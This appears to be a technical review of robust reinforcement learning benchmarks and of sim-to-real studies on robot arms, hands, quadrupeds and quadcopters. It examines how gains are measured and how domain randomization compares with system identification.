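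Chen and colleagues convert each return $\bar R$ into a score,

$$S = 100\,\frac{\bar R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}},$$

with fixed reference returns for each task. On Hopper, a score of 0 is a random policy's return of about −20, and a score of 100 is an expert's return of about 3,234. One point is therefore worth about 33 units of return on Hopper and 124 on HalfCheetah.

The robust methods scored higher on average at every level, but their lead shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest shifts (Q1) to 5.1 at the strongest (Q4). Both groups' scores declined, but the robust methods lost 5.2 points more than the standard ones. If the robust methods resisted shift better, one would expect their lead to grow as the shifts became larger.

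The robust methods' lead could shrink from Q1 to Q4 even if they were no more robust than the standard methods. Suppose the standard methods score 60 at Q1 and 30 at Q4, and the robust methods score 70.3 and 35.1. Both groups lose about half their score, and the robust group is better at the task throughout. The actual averages may follow some other pattern, but a lead that is largest near the nominal setting suggests that better ordinary performance explains part of it. The gap in the nominal setting would help separate robustness from ordinary performance. Chen and colleagues tested that setting, but their comparison of the groups starts at Q1.

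A larger change isn't always a harder one, either. For a robot arm reaching for a target, motor strength is set to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 or 2 times normal. Doubling the strength counts as the most severe change because 2 is furthest from 1, although an arm with a tenth of its strength probably has the harder task. The preprint's test of a camera-guided robot policy is a clearer example. Blurring the images altered them by only 13% but reduced performance to a third of normal, while a brightness change altered the same images about seven times as much and barely reduced performance.

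### Paired and pooled gains

Chen and colleagues group the robust methods into families and report two gains for each. The pooled gain is the family's average score minus the average score of all six standard algorithms. The paired gain compares each method with its own base learner under the same conditions and averages the differences. For a family in which every method has a matching base learner, the two are related by

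$$\text{pooled gain} = \text{paired gain} + (\text{base learner's score} - \text{standard average}).$$

If the family uses several base learners, their average score replaces the single base learner's score. The last term is positive whenever a robust method is built on a good ordinary algorithm, so it does not measure robustness.

The families differ in where they add robustness to training. Environment-centric methods (domain randomization and RARL) change the simulated physics or push the robot during training. Learner-centric methods change what the policy learns from its experience, for example by adding an adversary that falsifies observations. Data-centric methods rewrite or extend a fixed dataset. Generative methods train a model of the environment and use its predicted futures to improve the policy. Their average gains, with 95% intervals, are as follows.

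| Family | Methods with a matching base learner | Paired gain | Pooled gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment-centric, online | 2 | +6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | +9.6 (7.3 to 11.8) |
| Learner-centric, online | 3 | +5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | +9.5 (7.2 to 11.8) |
| Learner-centric, offline | 1 | +3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | +2.9 (1.3 to 4.4) |
| Generative, offline | 3 | +2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | +9.8 (7.9 to 11.7) |
| Data-centric, offline | 1 | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | +7.6 (4.2 to 11.1) |

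The generative family has the highest pooled gain in the table, 9.8 points, but a paired gain of only 2.5 points, which may not differ from zero. All three of its methods extend IQL (implicit Q-learning), a standard offline algorithm. The 7.3-point difference between the two gains is IQL's own lead over the standard average.

The average pooled gain of all 14 robust methods is 7.9 points when families are weighted by size. Plain IQL, which is not a robust method, has a similar pooled gain of 7.3 points. The average paired gain is only about 4.1 points across the ten robust methods that have one.

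IQL has no mechanism for coping with changed physics. Offline learners tend to overestimate the value of actions missing from their data, and IQL avoids this by never evaluating such actions. It fits a value function that leans towards the better outcomes recorded in the data, trains its critics on that function, and copies recorded actions, giving more weight to those that turned out better than expected. An algorithm that learns the nominal task well can still score well in a changed environment simply because its score was higher to begin with.

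The pooled gain is also harder to interpret for the online families, because four of the six standard algorithms in the average learn offline from fixed data and were evaluated on partly different tests. Comparing randomized SAC with plain SAC is more straightforward than comparing it with that average.

The paired gain of −0.1 comes from RSC-IQL alone. As in Robust-Gymnasium, RSC is meant to remove misleading correlations, so it may well gain nothing when gravity changes. On the pooled measure, however, its family appears to be 7.6 points ahead, with an interval well above zero.

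The averages also imply a poor result for RFQI, the distributionally robust method that did well in Panaganti and colleagues' own tests. Chen and colleagues left it out of the paired comparison because the library has no plain FQI to compare it with. ATLA-IQL is the only offline learner-centric method with a paired gain. It scored 3.8 points above IQL, which was 7.3 points above the standard average, so ATLA-IQL was about 11.1 points above that average. Since the three offline learner-centric methods averaged only 2.9 points above it, the other two, RFQI and RORL, must have averaged about 1.2 points below it. Chen and colleagues call RORL their strongest robust offline method. If it also beat ATLA-IQL on these 220 settings, RFQI was at least 13 points below the standard average, even though it was evaluated at its best checkpoint and the other methods at their last.

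The intervals come from a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the five training seeds and recalculates the gain. They account for random variation between training runs but not for the choice of tasks or methods. When only one method represents a family, its result is only weak evidence about other methods of the same type.

### Gains under physics the methods never trained on

Among the online families, the averages hardly support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that methods which explicitly model changed physics are more robust to it. Environment-centric methods have a pooled gain of 9.6 and learner-centric methods 9.5, with nearly identical intervals. The paired gains, 6.6 and 5.5, are also close relative to their uncertainty.

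The online learner-centric family consists of ATLA, ATLA-SA and RSC-SAC. None of them trained with altered gravity, bodies or motors, yet together they beat their base learners by 5.5 points in tests that mostly changed these things. Taken at face value, this is a gain under a kind of shift absent from training. NR-MDP failed to achieve such a gain on three of four tasks in RRLS.

Part of the gain may come from longer training, because the two ATLA methods trained for two and a half times as many steps as the PPO they are compared with. The training curves in the preprint show that PPO was still improving meaningfully between one and two million steps, so a longer run might have raised its score too. The environment-centric comparison is cleaner because those methods trained for as many steps as their base learners. The two methods paired with their base learners in that comparison are presumably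 randomized SAC and RARL with PPO, since the third method's base learner, plain TRPO, isn't among the six standard algorithms.

Their average gain of 6.6 points is therefore the benchmark's best evidence that training in disturbed environments helps, but it combines two situations. Most of the tests changed the size of disturbances that randomized SAC had already seen in training. For RARL, which trained against forces of up to 5 newtons on the locomotion robots, most of the tests introduced a new kind of disturbance.

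### How ATLA-SA trains against false observations

ATLA stands for alternating training with learned adversaries. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) introduced it to protect policies from an attacker who tampers with their observations. The adversary is itself a reinforcement learner. At each step, it sees the true state $s$ and adds a small error $\delta$, and the policy has to act on the false reading:

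$$a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s + \delta), \qquad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon.$$

The policy acts on the false observation, but the environment responds to the true state. The adversary's reward and the turn-taking work as in RARL. However, RARL's adversary applies forces to the robot, while this one changes only the policy's observations. In RobustRLlib, $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 on Walker, 0.075 on Hopper and 0.15 on HalfCheetah, with observations rescaled to a common range of variation.

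ATLA-SA adds two things. One is a penalty that Zhang and Chen proposed with colleagues in 2020, which discourages the policy from acting very differently in nearly identical states:

$$\kappa \max_{\|\hat s - s\| \le \varepsilon} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big).$$

The KL divergence here compares two distributions over actions instead of two over next states. To search for the nearby state $\hat s$ where the policy's behaviour differs most, the algorithm takes two steps in the direction that increases the difference, adding random noise to each. It then adjusts the policy to reduce that difference. The weight $\kappa$ is 0.3 on Hopper and 0.03 on HalfCheetah.

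Suppose the policy draws a torque from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a small sensor error moves the mean from 0.5 to 0.7. The divergence is $0.2^2/(2 \times 0.2^2) = 0.5$, so with a weight of 0.3 the penalty is 0.15. If the error moves the mean only to 0.55, the penalty is about 0.009. Because the penalty grows with the square of the change in the mean, it mainly removes abrupt reactions to sensor error.

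The other addition is memory, provided by an LSTM, a type of network that carries information from one step to the next. It gives the policy access to the last 100 steps. If a sensor reads too high for a whole episode, the policy can't detect this from a single reading, but it may be able to from the robot's movements over many steps. Zhang and colleagues found that policies with memory could be more robust under attack.

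RobustRLlib compares ATLA-SA with plain PPO, which has no LSTM and trains for fewer steps, so the gain combines the effects of the adversary, the penalty, the LSTM and the longer training. A PPO policy with an LSTM and five million training steps would control for the last two, but the library doesn't include one. Zhang and Chen also found that policies trained with the penalty performed noticeably better in several environments even without an attack, which is another reason to check the nominal score before crediting the method with robustness.

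### One source of disturbance at a time

In a separate test, Chen and colleagues held the task fixed and varied the kind of disturbance. They applied 22 conditions to Hopper, once for the online methods and once for the offline ones, which makes 44. The main ones, and the online method that led in each group, were:

| Source | Disturbances | Leading online method |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Random sensor noise; attacks designed to change the policy's action | ATLA-SA with PPO |
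| Action | Random noise; a constant offset; a push against the chosen action | ATLA-SA with PPO |
| Dynamics | Motors at 80% strength, fading or fluctuating; pushes of 60 newtons; noise in the state itself | Randomized SAC |
| Latency | Observations 2 to 16 milliseconds late; commands up to 8 milliseconds late | Randomized SAC |

Disturbed and delayed rewards required a different procedure because a trained policy no longer uses rewards. Chen and colleagues applied them during training and then tested the policies on the nominal task. The best-performing offline method varied with the source of disturbance.

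The disturbance a method is designed for seems to be a useful guide to where it does best, though the preprint emphasizes that it doesn't fully predict this. Each of the two leading methods came first on the disturbance it was designed for and on one other. RARL also targets changed dynamics but didn't lead there.

Three of the five dynamics conditions change motor strength, which randomized SAC's training had already varied by up to 10%. Its lead there largely reflects success when the size of a familiar disturbance changes. Latency is a more interesting test because randomized SAC had never trained with a delay.

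Randomization may have taught the policy to leave some margin for error, which could help when commands arrive late. But the SAC base learner may also explain the result, since Chen and colleagues found that SAC-type methods generally score higher than PPO-type methods on the MuJoCo locomotion tasks, including Hopper. Randomized SAC would have to beat plain SAC under delays to show that randomization helped. The preprint plots this comparison for each source but doesn't give the values. Its text reports only that online methods can gain a lot over their base learners on most sources, while most offline methods stay close to theirs.

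That also makes it hard to say exactly where a robust method does worse than its base learner. The only negative value in the preprint is RSC-IQL's −0.1 on the 220 changed environments, which is indistinguishable from zero.

ATLA-SA may do well with disturbed actions because its policy acts similarly in neighbouring states. A small motor error moves the robot into a slightly unusual state, where such a policy is less likely to overreact. Memory could also help it detect the constant offset, since that error repeats at every step. Chen and colleagues didn't test either explanation directly by removing only the penalty or only the memory.

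ATLA-SA's lead under false observations may partly reflect how it was tested. Two of the five observation tests use an attack that searches for the reading most likely to change the policy's action, and ATLA-SA trains against almost the same search. The attack, as the benchmark describes it, also requires a policy network without memory, but ATLA-SA's network has memory. Chen and colleagues don't explain how they adapted the attack. If it ignored the network's memory, it was probably weaker against ATLA-SA than against the other methods.

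Nearly all of these results come from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The exception is a test of misleading visual or spatial cues, which uses a door-opening task and includes only online methods. The ranking on Hopper may not hold for other robots, because a delay that makes a hopper fall may only slow down an arm.

### Several disturbances at once

Chen and colleagues also built two combined tests from the settings of earlier robotics studies. They ran both tests on their strongest online robust method, ATLA-SA with PPO, and their strongest offline one, RORL. RORL adapts SAC to fixed datasets and smooths the policy and its value estimates around the recorded states. It also lowers a value estimate when the estimates from its ten critics differ.

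The Hopper test varied friction, mass and motor strength, added noise to the torques and delayed every command by 8 to 16 milliseconds. The robot also received occasional pushes of 119 newtons, about twice the force in the single-source test. In the other task, Pusher, an arm pushes an object to a goal. Its test changed masses, damping and motor strength, made the control rate irregular, added sensor noise and moved the goal by 25 centimetres.

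Each combination of disturbances lowered scores more than any of its parts did alone, and both methods fell below half their nominal score. Of the individual disturbances, changed dynamics caused the largest loss on both tasks. On Hopper, delay came next, reducing the score by about two thirds. On Pusher, moving the goal reduced the score by about a quarter.

"Below half" understates the loss on Hopper. The robot loses two thirds of its score to delay alone and more than that to changed dynamics, so it must have less than a third left when both occur together. These figures don't show whether the disturbances make each other worse. If each one independently reduced the score to a third, both together would leave a ninth. A larger loss would suggest that they do make each other worse, and a smaller one would suggest that they cause some of the same failures.

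The Pusher ranges are extreme. The mass of the arm's links varied from 0.03 to 32 times normal, with each doubling equally likely, so only about a fifth of the draws fell between half and twice the normal mass. Joint damping went up to 1,800 times normal. A policy may fail under such conditions because the motors can't move the arm, which robust training would not fix.

The combined tests also don't compare robust training with ordinary training, because they include neither plain PPO nor plain SAC. Randomized SAC is missing too, although it handled delay best among the online methods and delay was one of the largest causes of failure. The results show that two good robust methods aren't ready for these conditions, but an ordinary method might have done even worse.

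### Budgets, task weights and replication

Chen and colleagues set most online training budgets according to the base algorithm and gave nine of the twelve offline methods one million updates each. A few methods kept their designers' budgets, which makes the offline comparison uneven too. On the locomotion and door tasks, RORL received three million updates and RAMBO two million, so any advantage they have there could come partly from longer training.

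The choice of tasks also affects the ranking. Every task counts equally in the overall score, and half of the online tasks use the three locomotion robots, where SAC-type methods are generally stronger. PPO-type methods did better in the maze and in car racing. A benchmark with more mazes and fewer running robots could therefore rank the PPO-based robust methods higher even if they resisted disturbances no better. This matters less for paired gains, since both methods in each comparison are tested on the same tasks.

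Eugene Vinitsky, who led the study of adversarial populations, sees this as a problem for the whole field. In *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms* (2026), he argues that researchers have plenty of benchmarks but no agreed procedure for ranking algorithms from the results. He thinks people care about a benchmark gain only because they expect it to carry over to some other problem, usually an unspecified one. In RobustRLlib, switching from pooled to paired gains moves the generative methods from first to fourth among the five families.

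The benchmarks have also had little outside scrutiny. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes both RRLS and Robust-Gymnasium as relatively young, with limited adoption. No independent replication of RobustRLlib's comparisons seems to have appeared yet, though the preprint is still new. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) offers another shared framework for attacks and defences, but it concentrates on false observations and on defences added once the policy is in use. It doesn't retrain the robust methods that Chen and colleagues compared.

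These comparisons and the preprint's additional tests on a humanoid and a drawer-opening arm all ran in simulation, so replicating the results would not show that the gains carry over to hardware.

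## Randomized simulators on real arms, hands, legged robots and quadcopters

Several studies have compared policies trained with and without domain randomization on the same real robot. In early studies on a robot arm and a robot hand, the policies trained without randomization failed almost completely. Later, a four-legged robot walked without randomized training, and a small quadcopter flew more accurately without it. Much of the disagreement comes from how well the nominal model described the robot. Randomization helped most when the model was poor, but wide randomization ranges reduced speed or accuracy when engineers had measured the robot carefully.

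### A pushing arm and a block-turning hand

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, trained a seven-joint Fetch arm to push a puck to a target on a table. They varied 95 simulator parameters. The mass of each arm link ranged from 0.25 to 4 times its default, joint damping from 0.2 to 20 times its default, and the puck's friction coefficient from 0.1 to 5. They also added noise to the observations and lengthened each 40-millisecond action by 1 to 8 milliseconds on average.

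| Network | Randomized training | Success in simulation | Success on the arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | No | 51% | 0% | 10 |
| Feedforward | Yes | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Feedforward with the last 8 states and actions | Yes | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| LSTM | Yes | 91% | 89% | 28 |

The simulated tests drew the physics at random, so the unrandomized policy scored its 51% under conditions it had not trained on. The effect of randomization is clearest between the two plain feedforward networks. The randomized one succeeded in 8 of 12 trials and the unrandomized one in 0 of 10 (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.002). The LSTM succeeded in 25 of 28, but its lead over the randomized feedforward network could be chance (p = 0.17).

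Peng and colleagues also retrained the LSTM policy with one group of parameters fixed at a time. Success on the real arm fell from 89% to 64% with fixed link masses (22 trials), 48% with fixed puck friction (27 trials), 29% with fixed action timing (17 trials) and 25% without observation noise (12 trials). Varying the action timing by a few milliseconds in training mattered more than varying the link masses over a sixteenfold range, which suggests that delay and sensor noise were larger problems on this arm than unknown masses.

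The randomized LSTM policy succeeded in 91% of trials with a bag of chips attached to the bottom of the puck. The bag lowered the friction, which training had varied, but its contents also changed the puck's contact with the table in ways the simulator didn't represent.

The nominal model in this experiment was poor. Peng and colleagues did little calibration, and the real and simulated arms' joints followed visibly different paths when given the same commands. An unrandomized policy trained in a well-calibrated simulator might have scored far above 0%, but they didn't train one.

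In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2018) did calibrate their simulator. They trained a five-fingered Shadow Dexterous Hand with 24 degrees of freedom to turn a block to one target orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or completed 50 rotations. To see which kinds of randomization mattered, they trained five policies with the same LSTM architecture and ran ten trials of each on the same hand, alternating between policies.

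| Randomization in training | Median rotations on the hand | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| All | 13 | 18.8 |
| All except observation noise | 8.5 | 15.1 |
| All except physics | 2 | 3.5 |
| All except unmodeled effects | 2 | 3.5 |
| None | 0 | 1.1 |

The physics randomizations varied masses by up to 50%, friction by up to 30% and joint damping from 0.3 to 3 times, often around calibrated values. The "unmodeled effects" were delays, play in the motors, lost tracking markers and small random pushes on the block. Removing either group of randomizations cut the median from 13 to 2, so neither helped much without the other. Simulated observation noise hardly mattered with precise motion capture, but when cameras tracked the block instead, leaving out the noise lowered the median from 11.5 to 3.5.

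These results are evidence about changes that a method did not model. The simulator applied torque directly to the joints, whereas tendons move the real hand, and it treated all contacts as rigid. No setting of mass or friction turns direct torque into tendon drive. The real hand therefore differed from the simulator partly in kind, yet randomization still helped a great deal. Random pushes and delays may have forced the policy to correct errors regardless of their cause.

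Even with randomization, the policy still performed worse on the real hand than in simulation. In 100 simulated trials, the fully randomized policy reached a median of 50 rotations, nearly four times its median on the real hand, where ten trials ranged from 1 rotation to 50. With a sphere, the hand never achieved more than a few rotations in a row. Andrychowicz and colleagues suspect this was because they had not randomized the parameters for rolling, or because a rolling object is more sensitive to details such as screw holes in the palm.

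Randomization also slowed training. Learning the task without randomization took about 3 years of simulated experience, or 1.5 hours of computing. Reaching the same performance with everything randomized took about 100 years of simulated experience, or 50 hours of computing.

One change had nothing to do with randomization. The hand dropped the block most often while tilting its wrist down, so Andrychowicz and colleagues locked that joint and fine-tuned the policy. The median on the real hand rose from 13 to 28.5. (They ran the two sets of ten trials at different times, and the individual scores overlap, so part of the rise may be luck.)

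### A quadruped that walked without randomization

In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) studied how much such design choices contribute to successful transfer on the Unitree Laikago, a four-legged robot. They concluded that randomization was neither necessary nor sufficient for transfer in their setting.

Xie and colleagues used PPO in a single simulator setting to train policies for two gaits, a trot, in which diagonal legs swing together, and a pace, in which the two legs on one side do. Both policies worked on the robot without further training. They then increased one disturbance at a time and recorded the most extreme value at which the robot stayed upright for more than ten seconds. The simulated limits are means over three policies per gait. They tested only one policy per gait on the real robot, to protect the hardware, and don't state how many attempts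 each limit took.

| Limit | Trot, simulated | Trot, real | Pace, simulated | Pace, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most extra mass (kg) | 9 | 10 | 20 | 8 |
| Lowest workable motor gain (Nm/rad) | 27 | 27 | 23 | 30 |
| Longest delay (ms) | 17 | 16 | 17 | 16 |
| Steepest uphill slope (degrees) | 11 | 4 | 13 | 4 |
| Steepest downhill slope (degrees) | 6 | 6 | 11 | 6 |

The trot's limits on the real robot match those in simulation except on uphill slopes, while the pace does worse on the robot in most tests. But the nominal model's errors were small compared with any of these limits, so a policy trained without randomization could already tolerate them. The manufacturer's figure for body mass is typically within 5% of the true value, and the robot's delay is usually below 4 milliseconds.

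This contradicted an earlier study led by Peng (2020), in which policies for the same robot model failed to transfer directly and had to be adapted on the robot. Xie and colleagues looked for design differences between the studies and tested two of them.

The first was what the policy observes. Xie and colleagues gave their policies an estimate of the body's velocity, which a Kalman filter (a standard method for combining noisy sensor readings) computed from the onboard sensors. The earlier policies had no such input. When Xie and colleagues removed the estimate from their own policies, the pacing robot couldn't control its sideways speed and often fell over sideways. Neither randomized training nor training with sideways pushes fixed this, since a policy has trouble correcting a drift it can't observe.

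The second was the stiffness of the joints. The policy outputs target angles, and a simple controller turns each one into a torque,

$$\tau = k_p\,(j_d - j) - k_d\,\dot{j},$$

where $j_d$ is the target angle, $j$ the actual angle and $\dot{j}$ the joint's speed. Xie and colleagues used $k_p = 40$, while the earlier study had used 220. Suppose a foot meets the ground early and the joint stops 0.1 radians short of its target. With $k_p = 40$ the motor pushes with 4 newton-metres. With $k_p = 160$ it pushes with 16, as though the ground weren't there. At the low gain, the joint rarely reaches its target anyway, so the policy learns to use the target as a way of requesting a force, and a badly timed contact does less harm.

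Raising the gain to 160 made the trot stiff and sensitive to contact timing, and it failed on the real robot. It also failed after training that randomized masses by 20%, inertia by 50% and the gain by 20 newton-metres per radian, with delays of up to 20 milliseconds.

In simulation, randomization even weakened some of these policies. Without velocity feedback, the randomized pacing policies tolerated a delay of 38 milliseconds instead of 12, but the extra load they could carry fell from 18 to 9 kilograms, although mass was also randomized. The robot did not need to tolerate such long delays, and the policies seem to have lost load capacity in gaining that tolerance.

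With the good design, the trot trained with randomization was slower than the one trained without it, reaching 0.9 metres per second rather than 1.1, both in simulation and on the real robot.

Randomizing a single parameter worked better. Xie and colleagues trained another policy while varying only the delay, up to 20 milliseconds. In simulation and on the robot, it tolerated delays of up to 32 milliseconds, about twice the limit of the unrandomized policies. The training thus improved robustness on hardware to delays longer than those the policy had trained on, and it required no guess about masses or motors.

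The evidence that randomization is unnecessary comes from moderate gaits on a robot with accurate specifications, and success meant staying upright, even if the robot did not follow the commanded speed. The engineers had also smoothed the motor targets, updated them more often than in training and corrected drift by adjusting the velocity estimates during use. On the uphill test, the real robot climbed a slope of only 4 degrees. A randomized policy might have climbed a steeper one, but Xie and colleagues report only speed and delay limits for their well-designed randomized policies on hardware. They expect larger gaps between simulation and hardware for running and jumping, and they note that other quadrupeds have needed a motor model or randomized delays.

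### What a wide range costs a quadcopter

Drone racing makes the performance lost to randomization easier to measure, because a cautious policy flies more slowly. In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) flew two quadcopters, with 3-inch and 5-inch propellers, around a figure-eight course of seven gates. They estimated each quadcopter's parameters from manual flights and trained four PPO policies for each, one with the parameters fixed at those estimates and the others with every parameter varied around them by up to 10%, 20% or 30%. They also trained one policy on parameter ranges wide enough to include both quadcopters.

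Each policy made three real flights of up to 12 seconds, the first on a full battery and the last on a nearly empty one. Ferede and colleagues also repeated every flight in the simulator from the same starting conditions. The results below are averages over the three flights.

| Training range | 3-inch: gates, simulated | 3-inch: gates, real | 3-inch: real speed (m/s) | 5-inch: gates, simulated | 5-inch: gates, real | 5-inch: real speed (m/s) |
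|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured values only | 46 | 5.7 | 6.5 | 59.3 | 9.7 | 7.3 |
| ±10% | 46 | 38.7 | 7.1 | 58 | 46.3 | 8.7 |
| ±20% | 43 | 35.3 | 6.5 | 58 | 48.3 | 8.1 |
| ±30% | 41 | 37 | 6.4 | 48 | 41.7 | 7.0 |
| Both vehicles | 42 | 31 | 6.4 | 53 | 46 | 7.8 |

Measurement alone wasn't enough to make the policies work on the real drones. Policies trained without randomization performed best in simulation but soon failed in real flight, while 10% randomization let both drones fly the full course. Wider randomization mostly made the drones slower. Going from 10% to 30% slowed the small drone by about a tenth and the large one by about a fifth.

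More randomization narrowed the gap between simulated and real reward. On the large drone, reward was 24% lower in real flight than in simulation for the policy trained with a 10% randomization range, and 15% lower for the one trained with a 30% range. But the 10% policy still had the higher real reward because its simulated reward was much higher.

The policy for both vehicles was about a tenth slower than the 10% policy on each drone. On the large drone it was faster than the 30% policy, although its ranges were wider overall. This is probably due to how the ranges were built. If the 30% scheme drew every parameter separately, as the description suggests, one motor could turn the craft much more strongly than another. Training on such lopsided craft may have made the 30% policy more cautious than any real drone required. The scheme for both vehicles varied the overall strength a lot but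 kept the four motors similar.

Wider randomization also let a single policy fly both drones. In 1,000 simulated flights, this policy crashed 5.4% of the time on the small drone and 1.2% on the large one. The fitted policies crashed on nearly every flight when tested on the drone they were not fitted to, even with the 30% range.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Learning A Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real RL Policy for Quadrotor Control?*, found that randomization harmed performance more and was less necessary. They measured the mass, inertia, motor response time and thrust coefficient (thrust relative to the squared motor speed) of a Crazyflie, a very small quadcopter. They then had it follow a figure-eight at up to 1.6 metres per second, in three trials of ten laps. A policy trained only on the measured values strayed from the path by an average of 2.8 centimetres, compared with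 about 0.6 centimetres in simulation.

They also varied one parameter at a time, first around its measured value and then around a value that they had deliberately set 30% too high. The real tracking errors, in centimetres, were:

| Parameter | Measured value, ±10% | Measured value, ±30% | 30% too high | 30% too high, with 30% randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 4.1 | 6.6 | Failed | Failed |
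| Inertia | 3.6 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Motor response time | 4.0 | 5.7 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Thrust coefficient | 3.4 | 5.0 | 10.7 | 3.5 |

Randomizing a parameter over a 10% range around its correct value raised the error by a fifth to a half, and a 30% range roughly doubled it. When the range was centered on a wrong value, randomization clearly helped only with the thrust coefficient, where it cut the error by two thirds.

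The mass result counts against the usual argument that a range only needs to include the true value. A range of ±30% around a mass that is 30% too high runs from 0.91 to 1.69 times the true mass, so it includes the true value, but the policy still failed. Most of the training draws were much too heavy, and the policy had presumably learned to fly those.

Small differences in this table are weak evidence. For the thrust coefficient, the 30% range gave a lower error around a wrong value (3.5) than around the right one (5.0), for no obvious physical reason. Chen, Yu and colleagues flew one policy per setting, picked at random from three training seeds, so the differences may partly reflect chance variation between training runs. The same caution applies to the results from Ferede and colleagues' drones, however closely the three flights of each policy agree.

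The racing drones failed without randomization, but the Crazyflie flew well without it, partly because it flew at a fraction of their speed. Its policy also requested total thrust and turning rates, which a conventional controller converted into motor commands, whereas the racing policies drove the motors directly. The conventional controller can correct some errors in the motor model before they accumulate, much as soft joints did for the Laikago.

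Chen, Yu and colleagues also rewarded the policy for changing its commands gradually, which gave an average error of 5.1 centimetres on the fastest figure-eight. Penalising sudden changes in acceleration led to failure at that speed, and smoothing the commands with a filter led to failure at every speed.

Both quadcopter studies probably make wide randomization ranges look worse than they would in long service. Apart from the draining battery, the vehicles flew in the condition in which the engineers had measured them. Wide ranges are meant to handle changes such as a bent propeller or an added camera, and these experiments mostly measured how much performance a wide range loses when no such changes occur.

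### PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2 at five widths

All these groups except Peng and colleagues trained with PPO, so the drawbacks of wide randomization ranges might be specific to that algorithm. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO with SAC and TD-MPC2, a method that learns a model of the environment and plans with it, but tested transfer only from one simulator to another.

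They trained each algorithm without randomization and at four widths. The simulator scaled mass, damping, motor strength, friction and limb length. For mass, the ranges were:

| Range | Factors for mass |
|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.85 to 1.15 |
| Moderate | 0.80 to 1.20 |
| Broad | 0.70 to 1.30 |
| Extensive | 0.50 to 1.80 |
| Shifted test | 0.70 to 0.85 and 1.15 to 1.30 |

All three algorithms could benefit from randomization, and none benefited consistently more than the others. SAC gained a lot on the walking and standing tasks of a simulated two-legged robot. Only the Broad and Extensive ranges fully cover the shifted test, but policies trained on them didn't consistently beat those trained on the Narrow or Moderate ranges with any of the algorithms. Training on the Narrow range did well with all three algorithms on a task in which a finger spins an object, although every shifted test lay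 outside that range.

One possible reason is that a policy trained on the Extensive ranges spends almost no time on robots that resemble the nominal one. If the simulator draws the five factors independently, all five fall inside the Narrow ranges in about 1 of 37 Broad draws and about 1 of 600 Extensive draws. Hamed and colleagues argue more generally that broader training spreads experience more thinly and makes the task harder to learn.

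The transfer scores come from the best training seed for each setting, tested for ten episodes in each of 15 fixed environments. They therefore don't show how often a typical run fails, which matters if wide randomization makes training less stable. Hamed and colleagues also didn't randomize delay or sensor noise, the two factors that mattered most on Peng's arm. Their study shows that the trade-off isn't specific to PPO, but it can't establish the best randomization width for a real robot.

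### Measuring first, then randomizing what remains

The alternative to randomizing over a wide range is system identification, which means measuring the robot and correcting the simulator to match. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) gives the main argument for it, which is that the real system may lie outside the ranges a designer has chosen, and ranges that are too broad make policies over-cautious.

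Some quantities need only a scale or a test stand. Others have to come from the robot's movements. Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*, estimate the mass, balance and motor behaviour of walking robots by looking for parameters $\theta$ that make the simulator $f$ reproduce recorded motion. In its simplest form, the problem is

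$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{t} \left\| x_{t+1} - f(x_t, u_t; \theta) \right\|^2,$$

where $x_t$ is the robot's recorded state and $u_t$ the command it received. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run existing walking policies on the real robot and record its states and commands.
2. Cut the recording into short clips. For each clip, set the simulator to the robot's starting state, replay the commands and measure how far the simulated motion departs from the real one.
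3. Try many candidate values of $\theta$ in parallel, and concentrate new candidates around those with the smallest errors.
4. Use the estimate to choose walking commands whose outcomes depend strongly on the unknown parameters, record the robot again and repeat the search.

The fourth step matters because ordinary walking may provide little information about some parameters. For instance, a robot's resistance to turning is hard to estimate if the robot never turns sharply.

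The motor model in this procedure shows what plain simulators leave out. Many of them deliver whatever torque the policy requests, up to a hard limit. Real motors fall short gradually, and Sobanbabu and colleagues describe this with

$$\tau_{\text{motor}} = \kappa \tanh\left(\frac{\tau_{\text{requested}}}{\kappa}\right).$$

If $\kappa$ were, say, 20 newton-metres, a request for 10 would yield 9.2 and a request for 40 would yield 19.3. A robot whose policy relies on the full 40 for a jump would land short. Training with randomized robot mass would make the robot jump more cautiously, but the policy wouldn't learn that extra torque requests yield less and less additional torque.

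Engineers can also train a small network on motor data and put it inside the simulator. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) does this for the Unitree Go1, another quadruped. Training already varied friction, masses and starting conditions by 5 to 20% and included random pushes, but policies trained before the motor network was added had considerable trouble on the real robot. The report gives no trial counts for this comparison, so it is only weak evidence.

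Measurement and randomization can also be combined. Andrychowicz and colleagues centred many of their ranges on calibrated values, and Ferede and colleagues got their best rewards with a 10% range around measured values. The Crazyflie results suggest that the thrust coefficient is the parameter worth varying when its measurement is doubtful, because it has a large effect and randomization made an error in it nearly harmless. Mass also has a large effect, but a scale measures it well, so varying it only adds difficulty. Inertia and motor response time had little effect even when they were 30% wrong. Xie and colleagues recommend much the same procedure, starting with simulated tests to find which parameters the policy is sensitive to.

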